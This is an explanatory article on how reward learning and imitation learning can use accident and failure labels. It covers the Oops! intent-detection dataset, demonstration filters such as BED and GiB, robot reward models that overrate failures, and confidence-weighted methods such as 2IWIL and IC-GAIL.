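# Using accident and failure labels in reward learning

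## What accident labels are and how rewards are learned from behaviour

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's behaviour or judgments to infer a function that scores how good a state, an action or an outcome is. A robot or another artificial agent can then act to make that score high. People can often show what they want far more easily than they can write it as a formula. But people do not always do what they meant to do. Suppose a camera records someone carrying a cup across a kitchen. The cup slips, and the recording ends with the cup on the floor. A learner that assumes the person intended this outcome will treat the recording as evidence that "cup on the floor" is good, and may score it as a goal.

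Models that recognise actions in video make a similar error. *Tragedy Plus Time* (Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang, 2022) describes a clip in which a man tries to hit a ball with a bat and lands on his face. The paper reports that standard recognition models class the whole scene as "faceplant". That label omits the attempt to hit the ball, which is the only part of the clip that indicates what the man wanted.

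An accident label marks a point in a video, or in any other record of behaviour, to indicate that the person did not intend what happens there. Human annotators can place these labels, and since 2019 researchers have also trained detectors to place them. A failure label indicates that an attempt did not reach its goal, whether or not any single movement was accidental. For example, someone who fumbles a cup, catches it and puts it safely on the shelf has had an accident but has not failed. Losing a chess game is a failure that involves no accident. How a reward learner should use these labels depends on how it infers rewards from behaviour.

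### From behaviour to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) that collects as much of the reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are recorded pieces of behaviour, and searches for a reward that would explain the behaviour. An agent can then run ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward.

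*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that any set of demonstrations is optimal under infinitely many rewards. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. Some inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods use a heuristic to choose a single reward, which risks ruling out the true one. Bayesian IRL keeps every candidate and gives each a probability. It starts with a prior probability for each reward R, multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions if R were what the person wanted, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

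The middle step needs a theory of how wants turn into actions. The usual one is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often but not always. In the form that Chan and van der Schaar credit to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), the probability of action a in situation s is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,b))} \;\propto\; \exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,a)),$$

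where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the person. Q is the value of an action: the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the person can expect under R from taking a in s and then carrying on with their usual policy. The number β, which can be anything from zero upwards, expresses how much confidence the learner has in the person's competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the person wants, so behaviour carries no information about the reward. As β grows, the best action takes nearly all of the probability.

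An example shows how an accident affects this calculation. A person holding a cup can either set it on a shelf or let it go. If the person wants the cup on the shelf, setting it down is worth 1 and letting go is worth 0; if the person wants it on the floor, the values swap. With β = 2, the probability of letting go is about 0.12 under the first reward and 0.88 under the second. One drop therefore multiplies the odds that the person wants the cup on the floor by e², or about 7.4, and one placement divides them by the same factor. A learner that starts with even odds and sees ten placements and one drop ends with odds of e¹⁸ to one, or about 66 million to one, that the person wants the cup on the shelf.

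Noisy rationality can therefore accommodate an occasional accident if the learner also has many recordings in which things went right. It does much worse with a single recording, or with recordings from a source that collects accidents. Lowering β helps little because it weakens the evidence from successful placements as well as from drops. At β = 0.5, each drop or placement shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.65. An accident label could in principle separate the good evidence from the bad, but the basic formula has no way to include one. It treats every movement in the record as a choice, and a drop as a choice of low value. Extensions of the likelihood can incorporate the label.

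Bayesian IRL is also slow to compute, whether or not the data include accidents. Each candidate reward has its own Q, and computing Q means solving a reinforcement-learning problem. Chan and van der Schaar observe that a single solution can take hours with deep networks, and that the original sampling method would need thousands of them. Their own method avoids solving a new problem for each candidate by training one network for the distribution over rewards and another for the policy, with a constraint that keeps the two consistent. Another approach is to train a reward model, a network that outputs a score directly, often from a video and a written instruction. A reward model needs no explicit theory of noisy choice, but its trainers still have to decide what score the dropped cup should get.

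### What an intent detector outputs

An intent detector is a model that assigns each segment of behaviour a class or a probability of being intentional. Much of the research on these detectors uses one dataset, which Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) introduced in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*. They downloaded compilations of "fail" videos from YouTube, used software to cut them into scenes, and discarded scenes shorter than 3 seconds or longer than 30. That left 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in all, with a median length of 7.6 seconds.

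Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then watched the labelled portion of the clips and marked the moment at which the action starts to become unintentional. Three workers marked each video. The median standard deviation between them was 6.6% of the video's length, about half a second, which is good agreement for a judgment of this kind. Epstein and colleagues removed videos in which most workers saw no failure, and videos in which the failure came at the very beginning or end, since that usually pointed to a bad cut. They ended up with 7,368 labelled videos for training and 6,739 for testing. (Later users of the dataset report somewhat different counts.)

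*Self-supervised Learning for Unintentional Action Prediction* (Zatsarynna, Abu Farha and Gall, 2022) uses a single marked moment in each video to sort clips into three classes. It divides the video into one-second clips at intervals of a quarter of a second. It labels clips that end before the marked moment as intentional, clips that straddle it as transitional, and all later clips as unintentional.

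The last part of the rule, which labels everything after the mark as unintentional, is a problem for a reward learner. If a cup falls in the third second and its owner kneels to gather the pieces in the fifth, the kneeling counts as unintentional, although it is deliberate and is good evidence of where the person thinks cups belong. It is also a problem that everything before the mark counts as intentional, including any bad decision that made the accident inevitable. Zatsarynna and colleagues also found that a substantial number of the videos contain several unrelated scenes because the automatic cutting failed, so a label can continue past the accident into footage of someone else.

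The labels record how an action looked to strangers, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they had meant to do. The strangers' impression can change with details of presentation. Epstein and colleagues cite evidence that playback speed substantially affects how intentional an action seems. A person getting into a chair, for example, appears to sit down if the movement is slow and to fall if it is sudden.

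### How accurate the detectors are

The strongest 2019 baseline was a convolutional network that Epstein and colleagues trained on Kinetics, over 600,000 videos with action labels, and then fine-tuned on their own labels. It classified 64.0% of clips correctly, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The same network without the Kinetics training reached 59.4%, and a classifier that used only the amount of motion reached 44.0%.

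Chance is a weak baseline here because the classes are uneven. Duka and colleagues (2022) count 18,069 intentional, 4,137 transitional and 19,679 unintentional clips in the labelled data in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Training for Unintentional Action Recognition*. Always answering "unintentional" would be right for 47% of these clips.

Their own system raised the three-way accuracy to 76.9%, which still appears to be the best published figure for this task. It classifies each clip by combining features from a pre-trained image model with information from the rest of the video. A final layer then enforces a plausible order of labels, from intentional to transitional to unintentional. This layer accounts for 2.6 points of the accuracy. It suits fail videos, in which something always goes wrong, but it could produce wrong labels on ordinary demonstrations, because most contain no accident and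 in some the person recovers and finishes the job.

More recent work has made progress on a related task, finding the moment when the action goes wrong. *SPIKE-RL* (Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that takes in video and text. At each step, the model writes several guesses about what will happen next and scores how plausible each one is before and after the new frame arrives. The method measures surprise as the size of the shift between the two sets of scores, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It predicts that the action goes wrong at the most surprising moment. The table gives the percentage of Oops! test videos in which each method's prediction fell close enough to the human mark.

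| Method | Within 0.25 s | Within 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.8 | 25.9 |
| Kinetics-trained baseline, Epstein and colleagues | 46.7 | 75.9 |
| Best system of Duka and colleagues | 42.8 | 72.8 |
| SPIKE-RL, Ravi and colleagues | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| A further human annotator | 62.1 | 88.0 |

SPIKE-RL matches a human annotator at the quarter-second threshold, but the annotators' own marks typically spread by half a second, so that threshold is finer than the labels can support. The one-second threshold is more useful for reward learning. At that threshold, SPIKE-RL falls below the 2019 baseline, which Ravi and colleagues leave out of their comparison, and well below the human annotator. It misses the moment by more than a second in about three videos out of ten. Not every miss is a clear mistake, because one failure can lead to another. Epstein and colleagues found that many of their own model's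 wrong predictions were reasonable. For example, the model picked the moment when a car hit a pedestrian, where the annotators had marked the car's earlier collision with another car.

Surprise is also different from lack of intent. Ravi and colleagues test the same system on FunQA, a benchmark of humorous and creative videos, and it does well there too. That is desirable in a surprise detector but not in an accident detector, because the system would presumably give a successful trick shot a high score. A reward learner that discounted the surprising parts of a video would then discount the shot, the most skilful thing in it.

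The 2019 baseline classed 27.6% of intentional clips as unintentional and 23.3% of unintentional clips as intentional, and it recognised only 43.9% of transitional clips. If a reward learner kept only the clips that the baseline classed as intentional, about a third of them would still be transitional or unintentional, based on these rates and the clip counts from Duka and colleagues.

If only one clip in twenty from ordinary demonstrations shows an accident and the detector's error rates stay the same, about nine out of ten clips it flags as unintentional will be intentional. The 2022 system would do better than this, and error rates measured on fail videos are unlikely to carry over exactly to a kitchen or a factory. Still, the proportion of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare accidents are. A dataset in which every video contains a failure also can't be used to measure how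 often a detector raises a false alarm in videos where nothing goes wrong.

### Slips, mistakes and visible failure

Even a perfect detector would not identify what sort of error it had found. Psychologists distinguish slips from mistakes, a distinction associated with Donald Norman's 1981 work on action slips and James Reason's book *Human Error* (1990), which video benchmark papers such as *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) still cite. A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan, while a mistake is an error in the plan itself or the beliefs behind it, even if the action goes as intended. A cook who knows which jar holds the sugar but reaches for the salt out of habit has made a slip. If the cook reaches for the salt because they believe that jar holds sugar, they have made a mistake, and the video may look exactly the same.

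Slips and mistakes need to be interpreted differently. In a slip, the behaviour up to the error is good evidence of what the person wanted, but the error itself is almost no evidence. In a mistake, the person chose every movement but acted on a faulty belief, which the video doesn't show. For example, someone might misjudge the distance to a dock and jump for it when it is too far away. The bad decision comes before the fall, in the clips that the Oops! rule classes as intentional, so cutting out the fall leaves the bad decision in the data.

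Epstein and colleagues list errors of both planning and execution among the causes of failure in Oops!, along with limited skill, limited knowledge, limited perception, social errors and causes in the environment. One of their illustrations shows a man who fails to see a gate arm. Another shows two children in a competitive game that one of them must lose, and the loser need not have had an accident. They also sorted 270 videos into nine types of cause and compared their models' performance across them. The models had most trouble with environmental causes such as ice and with sudden interventions such as a swooping bird. They also did comparatively badly when the person could not see well or lacked some piece of knowledge, such as that fire is hot. An Oops! label is therefore best understood as a mark of visible failure that does not distinguish slips from the many failures that are not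 slips.

Newer detectors sort errors into types, but they judge errors against a written instruction. In *Post-Training VLMs for Video Mistake Detection*, Spurio, Zatsarynna and colleagues (2026) show a model a short cooking clip and the step it should depict, and ask whether the two match. For one of their two datasets, they separate slips (such as spilling water), which they attribute to carelessness, from errors of technique, measurement and utensil. This distinction is closer to what a reward learner needs, but one of their example errors is tearing a muffin by hand when the recipe calls for a knife, and a person who likes torn muffins has done nothing wrong by their own standards. On recipes absent from training, their method improves the F1 score, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, by 5.0 points over the next-best method. They report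 this as a gain of 11.6%, which implies that their method scores about 48 out of 100.

Terminology also varies across this work. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) defines a slip as a step that the person performs but that fails to achieve its goal. This definition depends only on the outcome, so it could cover both a cook who fumbles and one who carries out a wrong plan flawlessly. Unlike Oops!, the scheme also has a class for actions that repair an earlier deviation. This class would include the person kneeling to pick up the broken cup, and a reward learner could then count the kneeling as evidence. None of these schemes labels errors that cause no visible failure and break no instruction.

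A reward learner that has such labels, with all their faults, can use them in several ways:

- It can discard the flagged demonstrations, or just the flagged segments, and learn from the rest.
- It can keep them and multiply their influence on training by a confidence weight, a number between 0 and 1.
- It can treat failed demonstrations as behaviour to avoid, and look for a reward that separates them from the successful ones.
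- It can train a reward model on comparisons, so that a failed attempt at a task scores below a successful attempt at the same task.
- It can infer the goal that the person was pursuing when the attempt failed, which researchers have tried with models trained on Oops! itself.
- It can extend the noisy-rationality likelihood so that an accident has a probability of its own, separate from the value of the action.

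## Discarding flagged demonstrations, and what reward models lose by it

The simplest way to handle a flagged demonstration is to leave it out. Most of the evidence that this works comes from imitation learning, where a robot learns a policy directly from demonstrations without inferring a reward. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to output whatever action the demonstrator took in the same situation. The network learns to copy fumbles along with good grasps, so removing the fumbles ought to help.

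Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, measured how much harm the fumbles do. Their dataset, Layman V1.0, contains 1,200 demonstrations of five tasks by 15 people with no experience of robotics, who steered a robot arm by turning and tilting a phone. In simulation, they lifted a block, put a can in its place, and fitted a nut over a peg. With a real arm, they closed a drawer and moved a spoon from a holder to a cup.

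Some participants struggled with the controls and moved the arm to places irrelevant to the task, but still completed it. Others never finished. The dataset also includes staged errors, many of them by the first author, such as picking up the spoon efficiently and then throwing it on the table.

Sojib and Begum trained a behaviour-cloning network on expert demonstrations, then replaced a fifth of them with flawed ones and trained it again. On the nut task, success fell from 57% to 23% when the replacements were failures, and to 25% when they were clumsy successes. On the drawer task, it fell from 100% to 0% with failures and to 20% with clumsy successes. Discarding only demonstrations labelled as failures would therefore be a poor way to filter data for imitation, because the clumsy successes would remain.

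### Filtering by inconsistency

The filter that Sojib and Begum propose, Behavior Cloning for Error Detection (BED), needs no labels of either kind. It assumes that correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones and that correct ones resemble each other, while errors vary. BED trains a policy π and, at the same time, a weight w for each demonstration. In its basic form it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} w_i \,\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 \;+\; k\Big(m\,|D| - \sum_j w_j\Big)^2 .$$

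For each demonstration $D_i$, the first term averages the squared difference between the action a that the person took in situation s and the action the policy predicts, then multiplies the average by the demonstration's weight. Training can lower this term by shrinking the weights of demonstrations that the policy predicts badly, which tend to be those that differ from the majority. Shrinking every weight to zero would lower it further, so the second term pulls the sum of the weights towards m|D|, with a strength set by the constant k. Here |D| is the number of demonstrations and m is the proportion that the user expects to be good. The full version also penalises demonstrations whose path, as the network represents it internally, strays from the weighted average path. BED keeps the weights between 0 and 1, rounds them at the end, and passes only the demonstrations with weight 1 to whichever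 algorithm learns the final policy.

The table gives the success rate, in percent, of the same behaviour-cloning network with and without the filter.

| Task | Expert demonstrations only | One fifth replaced by failures | Same data after BED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift block | 99 | 71 | 90 |
| Move can | 69 | 59 | 67 |
| Fit nut | 57 | 23 | 52 |
| Close drawer (real) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Move spoon (real) | 100 | 20 | 100 |

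BED recovers most of the loss, but the test conditions favored it. The correct demonstrations came from one expert, the first author, except on the nut task, where they came from an existing dataset. The failures came from novices, so BED could do well just by telling operators apart. Its results on staged errors are consistent with this. Over the five tasks, it wrongly kept 27 of 104 staged errors, compared with 15 of 104 genuine failures and 8 of 104 clumsy successes. Sojib and Begum attribute the difference to features that the expert's staged errors share with correct demonstrations, such as efficient movement. In a home, the same person would supply both good and bad demonstrations, so BED couldn't rely on differences between operators.

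BED was also given the right value of m, which sets how many demonstrations it discards, in these tests. When it was set to discard 60 of 150 demonstrations and only 15 were bad, it removed all 15 and 45 good ones. A variant without this quota did better on the can task, wrongly discarding two or three good demonstrations in each mixture and keeping at most five bad ones.

An accident detector could supply the same zeros and ones, and it would work even if errors were in the majority. But the 2019 Oops! baseline raises so many false alarms that discarding everything it flags would remove more than a quarter of the good material.

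### Keeping the good parts

Throwing away a whole demonstration for one slip is wasteful, especially when the task has several steps and the demonstrator is tired. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, try to save the steps that went well. GiB first runs BED, which yields a weight for each demonstration and a network that turns each moment into a vector z. A script then cuts every demonstration into a fixed number of subtasks, using cues such as the gripper opening. For each subtask, GiB pools the vectors from the demonstrations that BED passed and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ. It scores each moment of every demonstration by the Mahalanobis distance

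$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)},$$

which measures how far z lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. GiB averages the distance over each subtask and drops the highest-scoring subtasks, up to a number that the user sets. It can therefore rescue a good step from a bad demonstration, and it can also remove a bad step from a demonstration that BED had passed.

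For the simulated tests, Sojib and colleagues mixed 30 or 40 expert demonstrations with 20 or 30 from people without technical backgrounds. For the real robot, two of the researchers imitated common user errors, because it seemed unsafe to let novices make them on the arm. The table gives success rates in percent. "Known bad removed" means the researchers themselves took out the demonstrations they knew to be flawed.

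| Task | All data | Known bad removed | BED | GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit nut | 34 | 45 | 45 | 49 |
| Put away mug | 73 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Make coffee | 73 | 81 | 74 | 76 |
| Kitchen, seven steps | 79 | 77 | 87 | 87 |
| Real robot, three steps | 15 | 15 | 45 | 70 |

In simulation, GiB's average of 73% beats the 65% for unfiltered data, but its lead over BED (71%) is smaller than the variation between training runs. The real-robot result looks much stronger but is harder to interpret. Training on the 40 good demonstrations alone gave 15% success, the same as training on all 60. BED reached 45%, even though perfect filtering would have left it with those same 40. Either the filters kept something useful from the bad demonstrations, or success varies a lot from one trained policy to the next. Each 15% figure comes from three successes in 20 trials.

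Inconsistency is an imperfect proxy for harm. In one coffee demonstration, GiB's distance peaks when the robot nudges a fallen pod upright, because such repairs are rare in the data. The distance then declines as the robot recovers. Sojib and colleagues suggest using that decline to detect recoveries, but GiB does not yet do so. GiB also misidentifies the current step when someone retries a failed one, because the script expects a fixed number of steps.

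Other filters can do worse than no filter. In the same simulated tests, a method called S2I, which ranks segments by learned preferences, lowered average success to 39%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produces worse policies than choosing them at random. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) distinguishes demonstrations that degrade a policy from those that merely look unusual. Some unusual demonstrations are useful. Sojib and Begum cite an older dataset in which roundabout but successful demonstrations made the policy more robust because they covered more situations.

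On balance, discarding helps imitation when the filter is decent. But BED and GiB both learn policies, and neither infers a reward.

### Why a reward model needs the failures

A policy can learn from successes alone because the probabilities of its possible actions must sum to one. Training that makes the demonstrated action more likely makes the alternatives less likely, including those that would drop the cup, even if the data contains no drops. A reward model's scores have no such constraint, so giving a high score to a cup on a shelf does not by itself lower the score of a cup on the floor. If every training video is a success with the maximum score, a network that gives everything the maximum score fits the data perfectly.

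Many trainers ask reward models to predict progress instead of giving a single score, so frame t of a successful video with T frames should score t/T. A model that tracks only elapsed time then fits the data perfectly. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how easily this goes unnoticed. They tested 27 systems that score robot videos, partly by using a standard measure, the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time in successful videos. A control that used only elapsed time scored a perfect 1.000 on this measure, higher than every real model.

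Policies and reward models also encounter different inputs after training. A competent policy mostly stays near situations that its demonstrations covered, and in each it needs only one action that works. It still needs some experience of trouble, since a slip may put it in a situation that no clean demonstration covered. A reward model has to score whatever a learning robot tries, and most early attempts fail. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a reward model that learns from failures by comparing them with successes, makes the same point about failures that arise from exploration and compounding errors.

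The robot also searches for behaviour that scores well, so it may learn to repeat any failure that the reward model overrates. Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to be more faithful the harder its scores are optimised. Training a policy on those scores requires the most faithfulness, while sorting finished recordings requires relatively little.

### The test on robot failures

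In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models in robotics score behaviour too highly because bad behaviour has been filtered out of the data. Robot datasets exist mainly to train policies by imitation, so the people who compile them prefer expert demonstrations and drop the rest. Reward models are then trained on the same filtered data.

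Their test uses RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites choose tasks, run robot policies on them, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues took 723 tasks with two to six attempts each and tried three reward models:

- ReWiND, which they trained on expert robot demonstrations and on artificial failures made by altering successful videos.
- GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to score a video's frames in shuffled order.
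- Dopamine, a vision-language model that its developers fine-tuned to judge progress, and which also sees a picture of the goal.

Tian and colleagues took every pair of attempts at the same task that had received different human scores and checked whether each model's total reward ranked the two in the same order. Guessing would be right half the time. The three models' accuracy was 0.72 to 0.77 on pick-and-place tasks, in the low to middle 0.6s on turning objects to a new position and on pouring, and 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use. The tool-use and pouring results are based on far less data, with 47 and 30 tasks respectively, compared with 427 for pick-and-place.

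These figures show that the models score attempts inaccurately, but not whether the scores are too high or too low. Adding the same bonus to every attempt would leave their order unchanged, and underrating good attempts would also reduce accuracy. The evidence that the models score too high comes from individual videos. In one, a robot has to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. It knocks the lid into the bowl, and all three models still give high rewards. In another, the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising while nuts spill outside the plate.

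Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, in three versions. The first used only text. A language model condensed the RoboArena evaluators' comments into short descriptions of how attempts at the given task go wrong, which made little difference. Adding images from real failed attempts raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place, where failures tend to be obvious, but did not help on the hardest tasks.

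In the last version, the example also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt. RoboArena has only one score per attempt, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the two as the human evaluator had. They used the worse attempt, with its scores, as the example. Accuracy rose by about 10% even on tool use and pouring. In a wiping task, GVL now lowered its score at the moment the robot dropped the wiper.

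The gain from these moment-by-moment rewards matters for accident labels because they also mark a moment. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment does not show that failures at one task improve judgments about another. None of the three versions added successful videos instead, so part of the gain may come from having any video of the robot and the scene, rather than from the failures. The last version also used human preferences to choose the rewards, and a recording of a failure does not contain that information.

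### Retraining without failures

*Position* makes an argument about training data, but Tian and colleagues changed only a prompt in their experiments and did not compare reward models trained with and without failures. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) address training data more directly in *RoboReward*, where they remark that data made up mostly of successes suits behaviour cloning but not reward models, which have to recognise failure and partial progress.

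Their main source of demonstrations contained only successes, so they made failures from it by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also included RoboArena, which contains real failures. They then fine-tuned a vision-language model with four billion parameters to score attempts from 1 to 5, and measured how far its scores were, on average, from the correct ones.

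| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Fine-tuning without the manufactured failures made the model worse, probably because every video from the main source then had a score of 5, so the model could learn to give a 5 to anything that looked like that source. This is the clearest evidence that training on successes alone damages a reward model. But it does not isolate the effect of discarding real failures, because Lee and colleagues kept the RoboArena failures in every mixture, and accuracy on RoboArena hardly changed. Much of the benchmark also consists of failures manufactured in the same way, which favours a model trained on such failures.

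Manufactured failures are a limited substitute for real accidents. ReWiND makes some of its failure examples by playing successful videos backwards, but as Liang and colleagues point out, a reversed video doesn't show how a dropped object actually falls.

### Other explanations for the generosity

One objection Tian and colleagues answer is that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents in their web training data. They reply that this is no substitute for examples that involve robots, carry human judgments, and show which behaviour deserves a penalty. The reply is plausible, since GVL ran on GPT-5 and still misjudged the spilled nuts. It also counts against using Oops! as a remedy, since its clips show people and its labels do not grade the outcome.

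Another objection is that the models lack information because they cannot feel force or hear a crack, and perhaps no amount of failure data would make up for that. Tian and colleagues answer that people judge the same behaviour accurately without touch or force readings. But Liang and colleagues' results partly support the objection. Hiding the decisive camera view made nearly every model worse, and for the five models built to take several cameras, two extra views more than made up for a poor main one. Missing information explains some of the errors, but it cannot explain a high reward for a plainly visible collision.

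Others would rather use a reward model that outputs an uncertainty estimate than collect dangerous data. Tian and colleagues respond that a model's rate of false approval is very hard to estimate without failures to test it on. This seems right, so even someone who discards failures from training should keep some for testing. The remaining proposal is to write rewards as formal rules that a program can check, for example in a logic that describes the order and timing of events. Tian and colleagues accept this as a complement, but doubt that such rules can cover everything that can happen in an open environment.

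Failure data is not sufficient on its own. Liang and colleagues found that no model reliably lowered its score when a robot moved further from completing its task. Among specialised models using a single camera, VLAC-Cut was the best at detecting setbacks, but its F1 score for them was only 0.27, even though its training included failures and recoveries. The general-purpose models noticed drops far more often than objects placed in the wrong location. A drop looks like a setback, but a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. This resembles the difference between a slip and a mistake, and suggests that accident footage would mostly help models detect errors that are already easier to see.

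All of these reward-model experiments also use robots' failures at tasks that somebody had described in words. An ordinary video of a person dropping a cup may come with no instruction, so the learner has to infer the goal as well as the score. Discarding the whole recording removes the part before the accident, which may be the best evidence of what the person was trying to do. Discarding failures also removes more evidence about difficult goals than about easy ones, because people fail at difficult things more often.

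## Down-weighting by confidence: two-step importance weighting

A learner can give a doubtful demonstration less weight instead of discarding it. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) worked out what that weight should be. Their example is an agent trained on professional basketball games, which average 14.3 turnovers each, plus unrecorded errors. Flawless play is scarce, but a fan who could never play at that level can still judge which moves were good, so confidence scores should be easier to collect than perfect demonstrations.

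The data in this setting are a mixture. Let x stand for a situation together with the action taken in it. A share α of the pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones, so the frequency of x in the data is

$$p(x) = \alpha\, p(x \mid \text{optimal}) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x \mid \text{non-optimal}).$$

The score r(x) is the probability that a pair x came from the optimal policy. The probability that a random pair both equals x and came from the optimal policy is then r(x)p(x). It is also α p(x | optimal). Setting the two equal gives

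$$p(x \mid \text{optimal}) = \frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}.$$

A learner can therefore average any quantity over optimal behaviour by averaging it over the mixed data, with each pair weighted by r(x)/α. Statisticians call this importance weighting. If a third of the data is optimal, a pair with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7 and a pair with a score of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.3. The weights average to one, and nobody has to sort the demonstrations into good and bad.

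### Adversarial imitation

Wu and colleagues apply these weights to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a policy against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. Its output D(x) is the estimated probability that x came from the policy. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy with −log D(x) as the reward, so behaviour that resembles the demonstrations earns more. In symbols, with p_π for the frequency of each pair under the policy π,

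$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid \text{optimal})}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

This reward is useful only during training. If the policy matches the demonstrations exactly, the best discriminator outputs one half for every input, so the reward is the same everywhere. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no lasting reward function that another robot could use. The policy also copies any flaws in the demonstrations.

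Two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL) corrects for the flaws when only a few pairs have scores. In the first step, it trains a classifier g to predict the scores of the other pairs. Each scored pair counts as a positive example to the extent r and a negative example to the extent 1 − r. With ℓ as the classifier's loss, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\big[r\,(\ell(g(x))-\ell(-g(x))) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(-g(x))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unscored}}\big[\ell(-g(x))\big].$$

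The scored and unscored pairs come from the same mixture, so ℓ(−g(x)) has the same expected value over both, and the learner can make its estimate less noisy by estimating a portion λ of that value from the unscored pairs. Wu and colleagues set λ to the unscored share of the data. In the second step, 2IWIL runs GAIL on all the demonstrations with the weights r(x)/α, and estimates α as the average of the given scores.

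Errors in the classifier carry over into the weights. The companion method, IC-GAIL, avoids the classifier. It leaves the demonstrations unweighted and adds non-optimal behaviour to the policy's side of the comparison, so that the discriminator has to distinguish p(x) from

$$p'(x) = \alpha\, p_\pi(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x \mid \text{non-optimal}).$$

The two mixtures can be identical only if the policy's own behaviour is optimal. IC-GAIL has no separate sample of non-optimal behaviour, so it reconstructs one by weighting the scored pairs by 1 − r(x). It avoids errors from predicting scores, but it is still affected by errors in the supplied scores. If those are wrong, both methods train the policy towards the same wrong target, s(x)p(x) divided by the average of s, where s is the supplied score.

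IC-GAIL also learns slowly when α is small, because the policy then makes up little of p′. Wu and colleagues set the policy's share to 0.7 instead of α, which biases the method. If the true α is one third, a policy that achieved a perfect match under this setting would show slightly more non-optimal than optimal behaviour. In practice, the policies did much better than that.

### The 2019 experiments

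The tests used five simulated bodies that have to move or swim forward. Wu and colleagues trained a policy for each and kept two partly trained versions of it. The three policies supplied equal amounts of data, so about a third was optimal. The datasets ranged from 20 pairs to 2,500. In place of human annotators, a classifier they had trained beforehand scored a random 20% of the pairs.

On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal, GAIL trained only on the scored fifth of the data, weighted by confidence, reached about 0.2 on the two-legged walker and at least 0.4 on the other tasks. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL both beat this baseline and unweighted GAIL by a large margin. IC-GAIL came close to optimal on four of the five tasks, while 2IWIL learned faster. Performance improved least on the walker, perhaps because it had too few scores. More unscored data helped both methods.

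Wu and colleagues also added random noise to the scores on one task, a four-legged "ant", and found that both methods tolerated it well. They take this as a sign that the methods can cope with human annotators. But no person scored anything in these experiments, and the noise averaged zero, whereas a person or a detector may misjudge the same kind of behaviour in the same direction every time.

### Using an intent detector's output as the score

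The probability that an action was intended differs from the probability that it was optimal, r(x). If unintended actions are never optimal, then r(x) = q(x)i(x), where i(x) is the intent detector's output and q(x) is the probability that an intended action is optimal. Dividing by the average cancels any constant factor, so i(x) gives the right weights as long as q(x) is the same everywhere. For example, people can plan badly a fifth of the time without distorting the weights, if they do so equally often in every situation. But if they regularly misjudge one shelf, q(x) is low there, and the detector still gives those mistakes full weight.

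Intention is a better guide than optimality in one respect. If an optimal policy never drops a cup, it never has to kneel among the pieces, so r(x) is zero for the kneeling, even though kneeling is sensible after a drop. A detector that recognised the kneeling as deliberate would keep it, but labels like those in Oops! would train the detector to discard it.

The scores also have to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the clips that score 0.8 are intentional. High accuracy does not guarantee this, because a detector can classify every clip correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and still output poor probabilities. Wu and colleagues train their classifier with the logistic loss, which belongs to a family of losses whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. They rule out the hinge loss, another common choice, because it does not yield reliable probabilities.

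Calibration can also fail to transfer. In the labelled Oops! data, about 43% of the clips are intentional. If 95% are intentional in ordinary demonstrations, and clips of each class look the same in both datasets, a score of 0.5 that was correct on Oops! should become 0.96. A learner that used the raw score would give far too little weight to good behaviour that looks ambiguous.

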